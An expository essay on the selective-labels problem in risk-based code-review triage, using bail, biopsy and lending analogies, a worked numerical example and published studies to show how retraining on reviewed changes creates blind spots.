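# Selective labels and feedback loops in risk-based code review

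## Review triage and the selective-labels problem

In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed edit to a codebase before the edit takes effect. Programmers call the edit a change, a diff or a pull request, depending on their tools. The author submits the change with a description and an account of how they tested it. Colleagues comment and ask for revisions, and once they accept the change, it merges into the shared code. Reviewers catch defects, suggest better designs and keep the code readable for whoever works on it next.

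Many teams are running short of time for review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at the company rose by 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI coding agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. One response is triage, in which an automated system scores each change for risk, sends the risky ones to a human and lets the others merge without human review. Such systems are already in use at scale. Meta's RADAR, for example, has merged more than 331,000 changes.

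Triage also affects what a team can learn about its code. People find defects mostly by looking for them, so a team that reads only the changes its model rates as risky will collect good evidence about those changes and very little about the rest. If the team then retrains the model on that evidence, the model's errors about the unread changes may go uncorrected. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call the underlying difficulty the selective-labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, here whether a change contained a defect. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases would get one.

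### The path of a change

A triage system is built around a model trained on past changes to predict which new ones will cause trouble. The model takes facts that a computer can record, typically including the files a change touches, its size and its author's history, and produces a risk score. Meta's version mainly predicts whether a change will cause a production incident, a failure in the running service that engineers trace back to that change. Its designers wanted it to catch as many dangerous changes as possible for a given percentage of changes flagged. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents.

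Someone has to pick a threshold before a risk score can be used to decide which changes need a reviewer. Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles of risk. At P5, only the safest 5% of changes qualify for automatic handling, and at P50, the safest half do. Teams can set their own thresholds, so the same change might merge without review on one team and wait for a reviewer on another.

When an AI agent writes a change to remove unused code, for example, Meta's pipeline first applies fixed rules that exclude certain areas outright, such as code subject to financial-reporting controls. The change's risk score must then fall on the safe side of the threshold. Next, a large language model checks the edit itself for signs of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. A change that fails any stage goes to a human reviewer. One that passes them all merges after a delay, during which a person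 can still reject it. Engineers then watch the running service and can revert (undo) the change if something breaks.

For the statistics, a real pipeline with many layers can be treated as a single triage model with two possible results. Either the model flags a change and a human reads it before it merges, or the model doesn't flag it and it merges without a human reading it.

### Bail, biopsies and loans

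The standard illustration of selective labels comes from the courts. A judge decides whether a defendant should await trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting whether the defendant would return for the court date if released. Someone training a model to make that prediction from past cases would have outcomes only for the defendants who were released. Court records can't show whether a detained defendant would have returned, because detention removed the opportunity to skip the hearing.

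Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. Which outcomes are missing matters more than how many. If judges detained people at random, the released defendants would be a representative sample of all defendants, and a model trained on them would lose only some precision. But judges try to detain the people they consider most likely to abscond or reoffend. The labelled cases are therefore the ones that looked safe to a judge, and some of what the judge saw, such as the defendant's manner in court, was not recorded. The paper also proposed contraction, a method that uses differences in judges' release rates to compare models with judges despite this selection. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they tested whether an algorithm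 could make better bail decisions than judges. Any rule worth testing would release some people whom judges had jailed, and there were no outcomes for those people to check the rule against.

Medical statisticians knew of the problem decades earlier. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 as verification bias, the error that arises in studies of a diagnostic test when only some patients have the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the blood test for prostate cancer as an example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's reading exceeds a set level, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about whether men below that level have cancer.

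Cronin and Vickers also use a hypothetical screening programme to show how large the distortion can be. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, but 40 of them have a biopsy anyway, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of the 55 with disease, a sensitivity (recall, in machine-learning terms) of 91%. If the disease rates among biopsied patients hold for everyone with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have the disease. The scan then detected 67 of 117 diseased patients, or 57%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whose scans are normal, rises from 58% to 91%.

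Lenders face a version of the selective-labels problem because a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) notes that the status of rejected applicants will never be known. The problem has persisted through several generations of scoring methods, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) still describes lenders who train and test their models on accepted applicants alone.

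D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this gap in a consulting job for a microlending company. If the model would have refused a loan that a human officer had granted, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. It had no such record for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have granted. The company could therefore measure the effect of being stricter than its staff but had no direct way to measure the effect of being more generous.

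Code review has the same structure in reverse. Courts and banks get labels for the people they considered safe enough to release or lend to, while review triage, like a biopsy programme, produces labels for the cases considered risky. Tax audits and government inspections, which *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) lists among the affected fields, also belong on this side. The direction affects which mistakes come to light. An overcautious bank never finds out that the customers it turned away were good, but when an overcautious triage model sends sound changes to reviewers, they find nothing wrong and the wasted effort is visible. In triage, the error that can stay hidden is passing a defective change as safe.

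### A running example and some notation

In a hypothetical example, a software team merges 10,000 changes a month, 2,000 of which touch the payments service. The team's triage model flags all 2,000 of these and none of the other 8,000.

| Kind of change | Changes per month | True defect rate | Defective changes | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | All |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 2% | 160 | None |

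Reviewers find and fix 80% of the defects in the changes they read. Of the defects that reach production, 10% cause an incident that engineers trace to the change that introduced the defect.

The team's rule seems sensible. A payments change is two and a half times as likely to be defective as any other change, so an hour of review finds more defects there. Still, the unflagged changes contain 160 of the month's 260 defects, because there are many more of them. The team doesn't know the defect rates in the table and has to estimate them from what its reviewers and production systems record. Readers can check those estimates against the true rates in the table, which are seldom known for real data.

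Four symbols cover most of what follows from this set-up. X stands for the recorded features of a change, which in the example come down to whether it touches payments. Y is 1 if the change contains a defect and 0 if it does not. R is 1 if a human reviewed the change and 0 if nobody did. The routing probability, written e(X), is the chance that a change with features X goes to a human:

e(x) = P(R = 1 | X = x)

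Statisticians call this quantity the propensity. In the example it equals 1 for payments changes and 0 for all others.

The team wants to know P(Y = 1 | X = x), the defect rate among all changes of a given kind. Reviews give only P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = 1), the defect rate among changes of that kind that somebody read, and they give it imperfectly because reviewers in the example miss one defect in five. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) expresses the gap by writing the observed outcome as a product, R × Y in the present symbols. The product is 0 when a reviewer reads a sound change, but it is also 0 for every change that nobody reads, defective or sound.

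### Missing at random, and missing for a reason

Whether the reviewed changes are representative of the unreviewed ones depends on why the labels are missing. In the easiest case, changes are selected for review at random, each with the same chance, so the defect rate among reviewed changes is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all changes.

A weaker condition will often do. Labels are missing at random given X if, among changes with the same recorded features, the chance of review does not depend on whether the change is defective:

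P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X) = e(X)

Review can still favour some kinds of change heavily, because the condition only requires that reviewed and unreviewed changes of the same kind have the same defect rate. The correction to the scan figures above relies on this condition, since it treats the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans as typical of all 400. If doctors had picked those 40 because of other symptoms, the estimate of 50 diseased patients among the 400 would be too high.

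The term "missing at random" can mislead, because some authors use it to mean that the observed cases are a random sample of all cases. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), which sets out several ways of handling the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, applies the term to training on released defendants only. That practice requires the released defendants to be a random sample of all defendants. The paper notes that it fails if judges based their decisions on the content of the case, which judges are supposed to do. The paper also describes weighting each observed case in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed, which needs only the weaker condition that the term usually refers to.

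The weaker condition fails when there are unobservables, which are unrecorded facts that influenced the decision and also bear on the outcome. Balachandar and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can see that a patient is in pain. The pain makes both a test and disease more likely, but the dataset has no column for it. Two patients with identical records can then differ in risk, and the one who got the test will on average be sicker.

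Programmers have hunches of this kind too. At Meta, a programmer whose change RADAR has approved may still choose to wait for a human reviewer, and presumably does so more often when uneasy about the change. A variation on the running example shows how this could distort the data. Suppose programmers may ask for a review of non-payments changes, and do so for half of the defective changes and 5% of the sound ones. Reviewers then read 80 of the 160 defective changes and 392 of the 7,840 sound ones. The true defect rate is 17% among the 472 changes they read and 1.1% among the 7,528 they do not, while the rate for the whole group is still 2%. An analyst who took the reviewed changes as typical would expect more than 1,300 defects a month in a group that has 160.

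Suppose a defective change of some kind has probability a of being reviewed, and a sound change of the same kind has probability b. Selection then multiplies the odds of a defect by a/b among the reviewed changes and by (1 − a)/(1 − b) among the unreviewed ones. In the altered example, these factors are 10 and a little over one half.

This kind of distortion can do more harm than shifting an average. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that read electrocardiograms to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the condition only with an invasive test. A patient whose electrocardiogram looks normal will usually have that test only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood result, so the normal-looking electrocardiograms in the labelled data come disproportionately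 from sick people.

Three models trained on patients who had the invasive test ranked those patients fairly well, scoring 0.740 to 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among untested patients, the same models scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the untested patients had no test result and the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute. But the substitute cannot explain the whole difference, since models trained only on forms of the disease that show up clearly on an electrocardiogram scored 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients.

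Labelled data cannot show whether unobservables related to defects influenced which changes were reviewed. A direct check would compare the defect rates of reviewed and unreviewed changes with the same features, but the team does not know the rate for unreviewed changes. Analysts therefore have to argue for the missing-at-random condition from what they know about how changes reached reviewers.

### Overlap

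Even a clean selection process can't reveal defect rates for kinds of change it never selects. The overlap condition, also called positivity, rules out such gaps. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, state it for any decision: given a case's features, every possible decision must have at least some fixed positive probability. They require this of every decision because they want to compare outcomes under different decisions. Learning defect rates from reviews only requires that every kind of change have some chance of being reviewed, so e(x) must be above zero for every x that occurs.

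A fixed threshold violates this by design. The triage model flags a change if its score exceeds the threshold and passes it otherwise, so e(x) is always 0 or 1. In the running example, it is 0 for 80% of the month's changes. For those changes, P(Y = 1 | X = x, R = 1) is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by the number of reviews, which is zero.

The same threshold fully satisfies the missing-at-random condition if it uses only recorded features and nobody overrides it. Two changes with the same X then always get the same treatment, and no unrecorded judgment can influence who reviews which change. Human judges differ in leniency, so similar defendants are sometimes treated differently and there is at least some overlap, but each judge also reacts to things that never enter the record. Automating the decision removes the influence of these unobservables, but it also removes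 the overlap.

Without overlap, an analyst can only extrapolate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that learning in this situation typically requires strong assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationship between features and outcome. In the running example, the simplest such assumption would be that all changes are alike. Even with perfect reviewers, the team would then apply the 5% rate from payments to the other 8,000 changes and expect 400 defects where there are 160. A more elaborate model would give a different number, but the team could not tell from the reviews which was closer to the truth, because the reviews are consistent with any number of defective changes among those 8,000, from none to all.

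A little overlap is much better than none, but the resulting estimates are fragile. In the 500-patient screening example, doctors biopsied 40 of the patients with normal scans, or one in ten. Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of those 40 patients have the disease and 87% if one does, so a single biopsy result changes the estimate by ten points.

The team in the running example lacks even that one in ten. Its only evidence about the 8,000 unread changes comes from production, where nine out of ten defects cause no incident that anyone traces.

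## What is recorded for reviewed and unreviewed changes

Production data are incomplete for the 2,000 payments changes too, even though a human read every one. When a reviewer finds a defect, the author fixes it before the change merges. The defective version never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have caused an incident. With an unread change, the team can watch how the code behaves in production, but no reviewer has judged whether the code was sound.

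Statisticians call an outcome censored when they can't fully observe it. In code review, outcomes are censored for both reviewed and unreviewed changes. The table shows what the team in the running example can learn about a month's changes. The team doesn't know the figures in the third column, except for the defects that reviewers found or incidents revealed.

| Group | Changes | Defective | Does the team know whether the change was defective? | Does it know whether the change, merged as written, would cause a traced incident? |
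|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, defect found | 80 | 80 | Yes | No, because the author fixed it |
| Reviewed, nothing found | 1,920 | 20 | Only roughly | Yes |
| Unreviewed, traced incident | 16 | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Unreviewed, no traced incident | 7,984 | 144 | No | Yes |

Bail leaves a gap on one side only, because all the missing outcomes belong to defendants in jail.

A triage team has to decide whether its model should predict defects or incidents, the two questions in the table. If it predicts defects, the unread changes lack labels, much as men with low blood readings lack biopsies. If it predicts incidents, the missing labels are among the reviewed changes. Triage then resembles bail, because the team has outcomes for the changes it let through and none for the ones it stopped. In the example, the 80 changes without incident outcomes were all defective. If they had merged unread,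 one in ten would have caused a traced incident, and the payments service would have had ten such incidents in the month instead of two.

### From a defect to a label

Before a model can learn from a defect, someone has to connect the defect to the change that introduced it. This takes no effort for a defect found in review, because the reviewer is already looking at the change. Defects that surface after merging are harder to trace, and teams do so using incident reports, reverts or an algorithm called SZZ.

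Incident reports are the most careful of these sources. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta reviews every severe incident to identify its cause. If the cause is a change, experts link it to the incident by hand. However, only serious failures start this process. Meta's criteria include the loss of a product's core function with no workaround, numerous critical reports from customers, and important problems with privacy, security, pricing or billing. A defect that occasionally shows a few users the wrong date would probably not qualify.

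Reverts are easy to trace because each one usually references the change it removes. They are less reliable as labels for defective changes, because engineers also revert sound changes, for instance when a launch is postponed, and often fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

Research on open-source software relies mainly on SZZ, a 2005 method named for its inventors' initials, to identify the changes that introduced bugs. SZZ first finds the changes that fixed a bug, typically by looking for bug numbers in the project's log. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) gives the example of a log entry that refers to bug 234. SZZ then compares the code before and after the fix to see which lines the fix deleted or altered. Finally, it uses the version-control command git blame to find which earlier change last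 touched those lines, and it labels that change as the one that introduced the bug.

The last step assumes that whoever last touched a faulty line put the fault there, but often that person only reformatted or reorganised the code. If a fix only adds lines, git blame has nothing to look up. Some defects also begin outside the code that the fix changes. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who renames a function but forgets to update the code that calls it. The fix alters the calling code, whose history doesn't lead to the renaming. According to *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), git blame cannot trace nearly a quarter of the bug-introducing changes in a large dataset from the Linux kernel.

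Kondo and colleagues tested several versions of SZZ on 79 fixes to Java programs whose developers had named the change that introduced the bug. The basic version found 52 of the 79 correct changes but also picked out 134 wrong ones, for a recall of 66% and a precision (the share of its answers that were right) of 28%. They then gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and let it search each project's history without a prescribed method. It mostly read descriptions of past changes before examining individual edits, and reached a recall of 78% and a precision of 77%.

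The agent disagreed with the developers' answer at least once in 22 cases, but it was wrong in only six of them. The developers' answer was wrong in seven, and the other nine had no single correct answer. In four of those nine, one change had introduced a dormant fault and a later change had triggered it by using the code in a new way. A triage team would have to decide which change its model should flag. After Kondo and colleagues corrected four reference answers and dropped the cases they couldn't settle, the agent scored about 94% on both measures.

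Tracing has become much more accurate, at least on small sets of well-documented fixes. But a tracing method needs a known defect to start from, and SZZ needs a fix for that defect. If nobody has noticed a defect, the change that introduced it looks the same in the data as a sound one.

### Waiting for defects to appear

Even when someone eventually finds a defect, the change that introduced it can go unlabeled for a long time. Lyu and colleagues trace one Linux bug, fixed in a storage device driver, to a rewrite of shared code four years earlier. The delay between merging a change and learning whether it was defective is called verification latency. Because of this delay, anyone training a model has to decide how long a change must go without causing trouble before it counts as clean.

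Under the usual waiting-time rule, the team picks a period and treats any change with no known defect at the end of it as a clean training example. *IRJIT* (2022) distinguishes three points at which a change can get a label. It gets a defective label if someone links a defect to it before the waiting time ends, and a clean label if the time runs out first. It can also get a defective label later, if the clean label proves wrong.

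Song, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A novel data stream learning approach to tackle one-sided label noise*, point out that the errors from waiting all run in the same direction. A defective change gets a clean label if its defect takes too long to appear, but no amount of waiting gives a sound change a defective label. They call this one-sided label noise. When a late defect does come to light, the model receives a second, correct example of the same change, though by then it has already learned from the wrong one. For some changes the second example never comes, because nobody finds the defect during the life of the project. (SZZ adds errors of its own in both directions, as its 134 wrong answers show, so labels that combine SZZ with a waiting time are not purely one-sided.)

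No waiting time suits every defect. Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam (2023), in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, cite earlier work by Cabral and colleagues, who found delays from one day to more than 11 years, with medians typically close to or below 90 days, and considered a 90-day wait a good compromise. But in a project whose median delay is 90 days, that wait gives a clean label to half of the defective changes that people eventually identify. Waiting longer would correct more labels, but the model would then learn from older code and habits, and the causes of defects shift as a project develops. For this reason, several studies of open-source projects wait only 15 days.

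When a team triages changes for review, the waiting time mainly affects unreviewed changes. Any defect a reviewer finds is known before the change merges, but a defect in an unreviewed change is recorded only if it appears in production before the deadline.

### Two company datasets

Meta built a model called the Diff Risk Score to decide which changes to hold back at sensitive times, such as weekends and the Black Friday sales, when few engineers are on duty or many people are using its products. Abreu and colleagues trained versions of it on 855,282 changes from one part of the company, dating from January 2022 to early May 2023. Of these, 1,981 (0.23%) had caused a severe incident. The other 853,301 served as examples of "safe" changes, meaning only that they had not caused a severe incident.

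This definition makes sense for the model's original purpose, which was to help Meta avoid severe incidents during certain periods. The negative examples are changes to which Meta's investigators had traced no such incident, whether or not the changes contained defects. A model trained on these examples learns what severe, traceable failures have in common, but nothing in that training teaches it to give high scores to the kinds of changes whose defects cause damage that goes unnoticed.

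Abreu and colleagues describe peer review as one of the checks that Meta's code goes through before deployment, so the incident record covers changes that had already been reviewed and often revised. A score trained on it estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident after review, but a team deciding whether to skip review needs to know how likely an incident would be without it. These probabilities differ most for the kinds of change where reviewers catch the most problems.

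Once the score is in use, it also affects outcomes. Meta blocks a change that scores above the threshold until its author has it reviewed and modified to lower the score. The author can also wait for the restricted period to end or ask a manager for an exception. If a modified change causes no incident, the original score might have been a false alarm, or the modification might have removed the danger.

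The incident record also supplies some of the model's inputs. One version of the score used about a dozen predictors, including whether earlier incidents had involved the same file or the same folder. Abreu and colleagues note that such a model could flag a change that only adds comments, which cannot cause an incident, because an earlier incident involved the same file. The opposite error, missing a risky change, is harder to notice. If the defects in a folder have never led to a traced incident, the folder looks safe in both the labels and the predictors. This matters when a team retrains its model on data that the model helped to produce.

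Amazon's Prime Video service has a smaller dataset with the same kind of label. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, started from 377 reports on incidents caused by changes. Amazon requires engineers to write such a report after an incident and to link the changes responsible. The researchers used a language model to extract the links and had experts check all of those from 2024. They focused on the 40 software packages with the most linked changes and kept only high-confidence links. The final dataset has 149 risky changes and 2,831 non-risky ones, which matches their estimate that about 5% of changes reaching production lead to a reported incident.

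The care taken with the 149 makes them trustworthy examples of risky changes, but it doesn't establish that the other 2,831 were sound. Kurup and colleagues acknowledge that not every faulty change results in a report, and give this as one reason their set of risky changes is small. Some of the "non-risky" changes may therefore have been faulty, and incident reports can't show how many.

The labelling rule strongly affects how common bad changes appear to be. They make up 0.23% of Meta's training data and about 5% of production changes at Prime Video. In the 14 open-source projects that Song and colleagues studied, where the labels come from later bug fixes, the share ranges from 2% to 44%. Some of the variation must come from real differences between the projects and companies, but a defect also has to do far more harm to trigger a formal investigation than to get a bug fix.

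### One month under three labelling rules

In the running example, these choices affect the comparison between payments changes and other changes. Reviewers find 80 of the 100 defects in payments changes. The remaining 20 reach production, where two of them cause traced incidents. All 160 defects in the other changes reach production and cause 16 traced incidents. The team could then calculate its defect rates in three ways.

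| Labelling rule | Payments | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Review findings only | 4.0% (80 of 2,000) | No data |
| Traced incidents only | 0.1% (2 of 2,000) | 0.2% (16 of 8,000) |
| Either one | 4.1% (82 of 2,000) | 0.2% (16 of 8,000) |
| True rate | 5.0% (100 of 2,000) | 2.0% (160 of 8,000) |

Review findings come close to the truth for payments but give no estimate for the other 8,000 changes.

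Incident data covers every change, but it ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Payments changes appear half as risky as the others because reviewers have removed most of the defects in them before production. Payments changes will look safer whenever reviewers catch more than 60% of their defects, since fewer than 2% of those changes then reach production with a defect. A team that judged by incidents alone could conclude that reviewing payments changes was a waste of time, and this conclusion would look more justified if the reviewers caught more defects.

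Pooling the two sources restores the correct order, and most teams would probably do it. It also produces the most misleading gap, making payments changes seem about 20 times as risky as the rest. Nobody read 144 of the 162 defective changes that end up labeled clean.

A formula makes the cause easier to see. Let L be 1 if the pooled data label a change as defective. Let d be the share of defects that reviewers find in the changes they read, and t the share of defects reaching production that cause a traced incident. If sound changes never receive a defective label, and if d and t are the same for every kind of change, then

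P(L = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) × s(x), where s(x) = e(x)d + (1 − e(x)d)t

Here s(x) is the chance that a defect in a change of kind x gets into the data, and e(x) is the routing probability from the first section. The formula also relies on the missing-at-random condition. With d = 0.8 and t = 0.1, s(x) is 0.82 for payments changes and 0.10 for all other changes.

One-sided noise would be relatively harmless if s(x) were the same for all changes, because every estimated rate would be too low by the same factor and the model could still rank changes correctly. Under triage, however, s(x) depends on e(x), which the model's own scores determine, so defects in low-scoring changes are the least likely to be recorded.

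A short waiting time widens the gap. If half of the traced incidents happen after the deadline, the pooled rate for unread changes halves from 0.2% to 0.1%, while the rate for payments falls only from 4.1% to 4.05%. A team that knew d and t could divide each pooled rate by s(x) to recover the true figures, but t is very hard to measure because it depends on how many defects in production have not been found.

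### An experiment with earlier labels

*A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Song, Minku and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment on code. Just-in-time defect prediction means predicting, when an author submits a change, whether it is defective. Researchers had been testing models as though every label arrived through the waiting-time rule. Song and colleagues objected that this ignores the model's purpose. If the model predicts that a change is defective, a developer will presumably inspect it, and the label will arrive much sooner.

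They called their alternative HumLa, short for human labelling, and tested it by replaying the histories of 14 open-source projects. The model predicted whether each change was defective, in order, and learned from labels as they became available. In the baseline, all labels followed a 15-day waiting rule. Under HumLa, a change got its label immediately if the model predicted it to be defective, and otherwise still went through the waiting rule. The researchers simulated developers' inspections by giving the model the label that SZZ had derived from the project's later history.

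The researchers measured performance by the geometric mean of recall on defective changes and recall on clean changes, so that a model cannot score well by calling everything clean. Earlier labels raised the score in 11 of the 14 projects, although in two of those the difference was not significant. The largest gain was from 0.551 to 0.622, and the largest loss was under 2%. When the simulated inspectors made mistakes, the overall gain remained significant only if they missed no more than one defect in ten. On another common measure, the gain remained significant at error rates of up to four in ten. The reviewers in the running example miss one defect in five, which is between these limits.

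Song and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of inspections. In one version, the chance of inspecting a change rose with the model's confidence that it was defective. This version needed about half as many inspections, with no significant loss of predictive performance, and it generally found more defects than inspecting a random half of the same changes. In Django, a web framework, inspectors saw 47% of all defective changes under this scheme and 31% under random selection.

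They then reversed the scheme and inspected the predictions in which the model had least confidence. The model learned significantly more from far fewer inspections. They still advised against the method, arguing that doubtful predictions are more often false alarms, so developers would spend their time on sound code and miss defects elsewhere. The result is an early sign of a conflict between finding defects now and improving the model. The same conflict arises when a team has to choose uncertain cases for review. Even with this method, the inspectors looked only at changes that the model had predicted to be defective.

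Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop online just-in-time software defect prediction*, re-examined the HumLa code and found several features that a working team could not reproduce. The most important was that HumLa compared the model's predictions with labels based on each project's later history, including fixes that arrived long after the 15 days. A team running the model would have only the labels available at the time. When Liu and colleagues rescored the predictions with those labels, the average fell from 0.638 to 0.576.

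Only the labels used for scoring had changed, so that drop doesn't mean the model predicted any worse. But a team could misjudge its model badly in either direction. The score fell in ten projects and rose in four. For Rails it fell from 0.622 to 0.397, and for the code editor VS Code it rose from 0.527 to 0.650.

The main finding of HumLa held up better when Liu and colleagues ran new tests on ten projects, with a different learning algorithm and a week allowed for each inspection. The models generally predicted better with inspections than without. In most cases, inspections also gave a more accurate estimate of a model's performance, even when they took as long as the waiting rule requires. Inspections therefore have an advantage besides speed, because an inspector can recognise a defect that would not have been fixed by the deadline.

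Both studies nevertheless test late labels more than missing ones. A change predicted to be clean still received a label after 15 days, and if a fix turned up later, HumLa gave the model a corrected example. Those fixes came from existing project histories, so the model's prediction did not affect whether anyone found the defect. In a team with triage, the prediction does affect this, because a change predicted to be clean loses the reviewer most likely to find the defect. The simulated inspectors were also limited to the project's history. If nobody ever fixed a defect, the inspector labeled the change clean, the model learned from that label, and the scoring counted a prediction of "clean" as correct.

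## How retraining creates blind spots

A risk model goes out of date as a codebase and its authors change, so teams retrain it on recent records. Abreu and colleagues warn that Meta's models may degrade and need periodic retraining, and Song and colleagues say that newly labelled changes can keep defect predictors from becoming obsolete. But if a team uses risk scores to triage changes for review, the old model influenced which of those changes anyone read, so it also shapes the data used to train its replacement.

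In the running example, one turn of this loop begins with the model scoring the month's changes. The team sends the payments changes to reviewers and merges the rest without review. Reviewers and incident investigators together record 98 defects. At the end of the month, the team fits a new model to these records and uses it to score the next month's changes.

The team can leave the 8,000 unread changes out of the training data, count them as clean unless someone traces an incident to them, or ignore review findings and train on incidents alone. Each choice can create blind spots, which are kinds of change that the model scores as safe, so nobody reads them and their real defect rate stays unknown. The mechanism and the remedy differ for each choice.

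The calculations below assume that the team can do 2,000 reviews a month and that each new model trains only on the previous month's records. They use expected values and ignore random variation.

### Training on reviewed changes only

Suppose the team read every change in the month before it introduced triage. Reviewers who find 80% of defects would have recorded defects in 4.0% of payments changes and 1.6% of all other changes. A model trained on those records ranks the two groups correctly, and the team starts reading only payments changes.

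A month later, all the new labels belong to payments changes. Without overlap, those labels can't determine how the model should score other code, so the score depends on the training method's default. If the team fits a new model with a method that sets undetermined effects to zero, every change gets a score of 4.0%. If the team updates the old model, the score for other code stays at 1.6%, and no later review can correct it. If AI agents then took over most of the work outside payments and its true defect rate rose from 2% to 8%, those changes would contain 640 defects a month, compared with 100 in payments, but their score would still be 1.6%.

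Models with more features extrapolate in less obvious ways. For example, large changes might be the dangerous ones in payments code, while one-line configuration edits might cause the worst failures elsewhere. A model trained on payments reviews would learn that small changes are safe and give those one-line edits its lowest risk scores.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this kind of error can be as large as the model's parameters allow. Their counterexample, Proposition 3.1 in the paper, translates directly to review. A codebase has two kinds of change. One-tenth are edits to application code, for which x = 1, and nine-tenths are edits to configuration files, for which x = −1. Every change of either kind is defective, and this never alters. The model estimates the probability of a defect as

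σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Its single parameter, θ, can take any value from 0 to an upper limit B. The team reviews a change if θx is at least 0, which means the estimated probability is at least 50%. Reviewers make no mistakes.

Training picks the θ with the lowest average loss, and the loss for a defective change is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the team had labels for every change, the average loss would be

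0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this function is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every permitted θ, the slope is always positive and the loss is lowest at θ = 0. The model then gives every change a 50% chance of being defective, which is too low but enough to send every change to a reviewer.

If the team starts with any θ above 0, configuration changes score below 50% and merge without review, so the only labels come from application changes. The loss on those labels is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining raises θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives application changes a 99.3% chance of being defective and configuration changes a 0.7% chance. The configuration changes, which make up nine-tenths of all changes and are all defective, are now in a blind spot. Retraining again gives the same result because the labels haven't changed.

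In this extreme case, all changes are defective, but the model cannot score both kinds as defective because raising the score for one lowers it for the other. The proposition shows that the retraining procedure does not rule out this outcome, but it does not show how often real models come close to it.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. They compared the results with the model that full labels would have produced. Training on accepted applicants alone gave a worse match than a method that allowed for the worst case among the missing labels. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference, which suggests that a code review team may not fix the problem by keeping its old reviews.

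### Counting unread changes as clean

A team can instead treat unread changes as clean until someone links a defect to them, as the waiting-time rule eventually does. *Today's cat is tomorrow's dog* (2025) describes a similar practice in models that detect security vulnerabilities, which outside the laboratory have to learn partly from "assumed negatives", code in which nobody has yet found a flaw.

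In the running example, the pooled labelling rule gives payments a recorded defect rate of 4.1% and everything else 0.2%. The retrained model flags payments again, so the next month's records come out the same and the ranking never changes. A defect in a payments change has an 82% chance of being recorded, compared with 10% for a defect elsewhere. Other code would therefore have to be 8.2 times as risky as payments to look equally risky. Its true defect rate would have to exceed 41%, or 3,280 defects a month, before its recorded rate overtook that of payments. If AI agents raised the true rate in other code to 8%, its recorded rate would be 0.8%, about a fifth of the figure for payments.

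The initial ranking happens to be correct, but the same rule would preserve an incorrect one. Suppose the team had enough reviewers to read the 8,000 other changes and began by letting payments changes merge unread. It would record a defect rate of 1.64% for the other changes and 0.5% for payments. The riskier code would look less than a third as risky as the rest, so the team would keep merging it unread.

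A team might instead fill in the missing labels with the model's own predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) implies that the error in the overall recorded rate equals the share of cases without labels times the average error of the predictions for those cases. In the running example, 80% of changes have no review label. If the model predicts a 0.2% defect rate for them when the truth is 2%, the team underestimates its true overall defect rate of 2.6% by 1.44 percentage points. The next model would learn the 0.2% rate from the filled-in labels.

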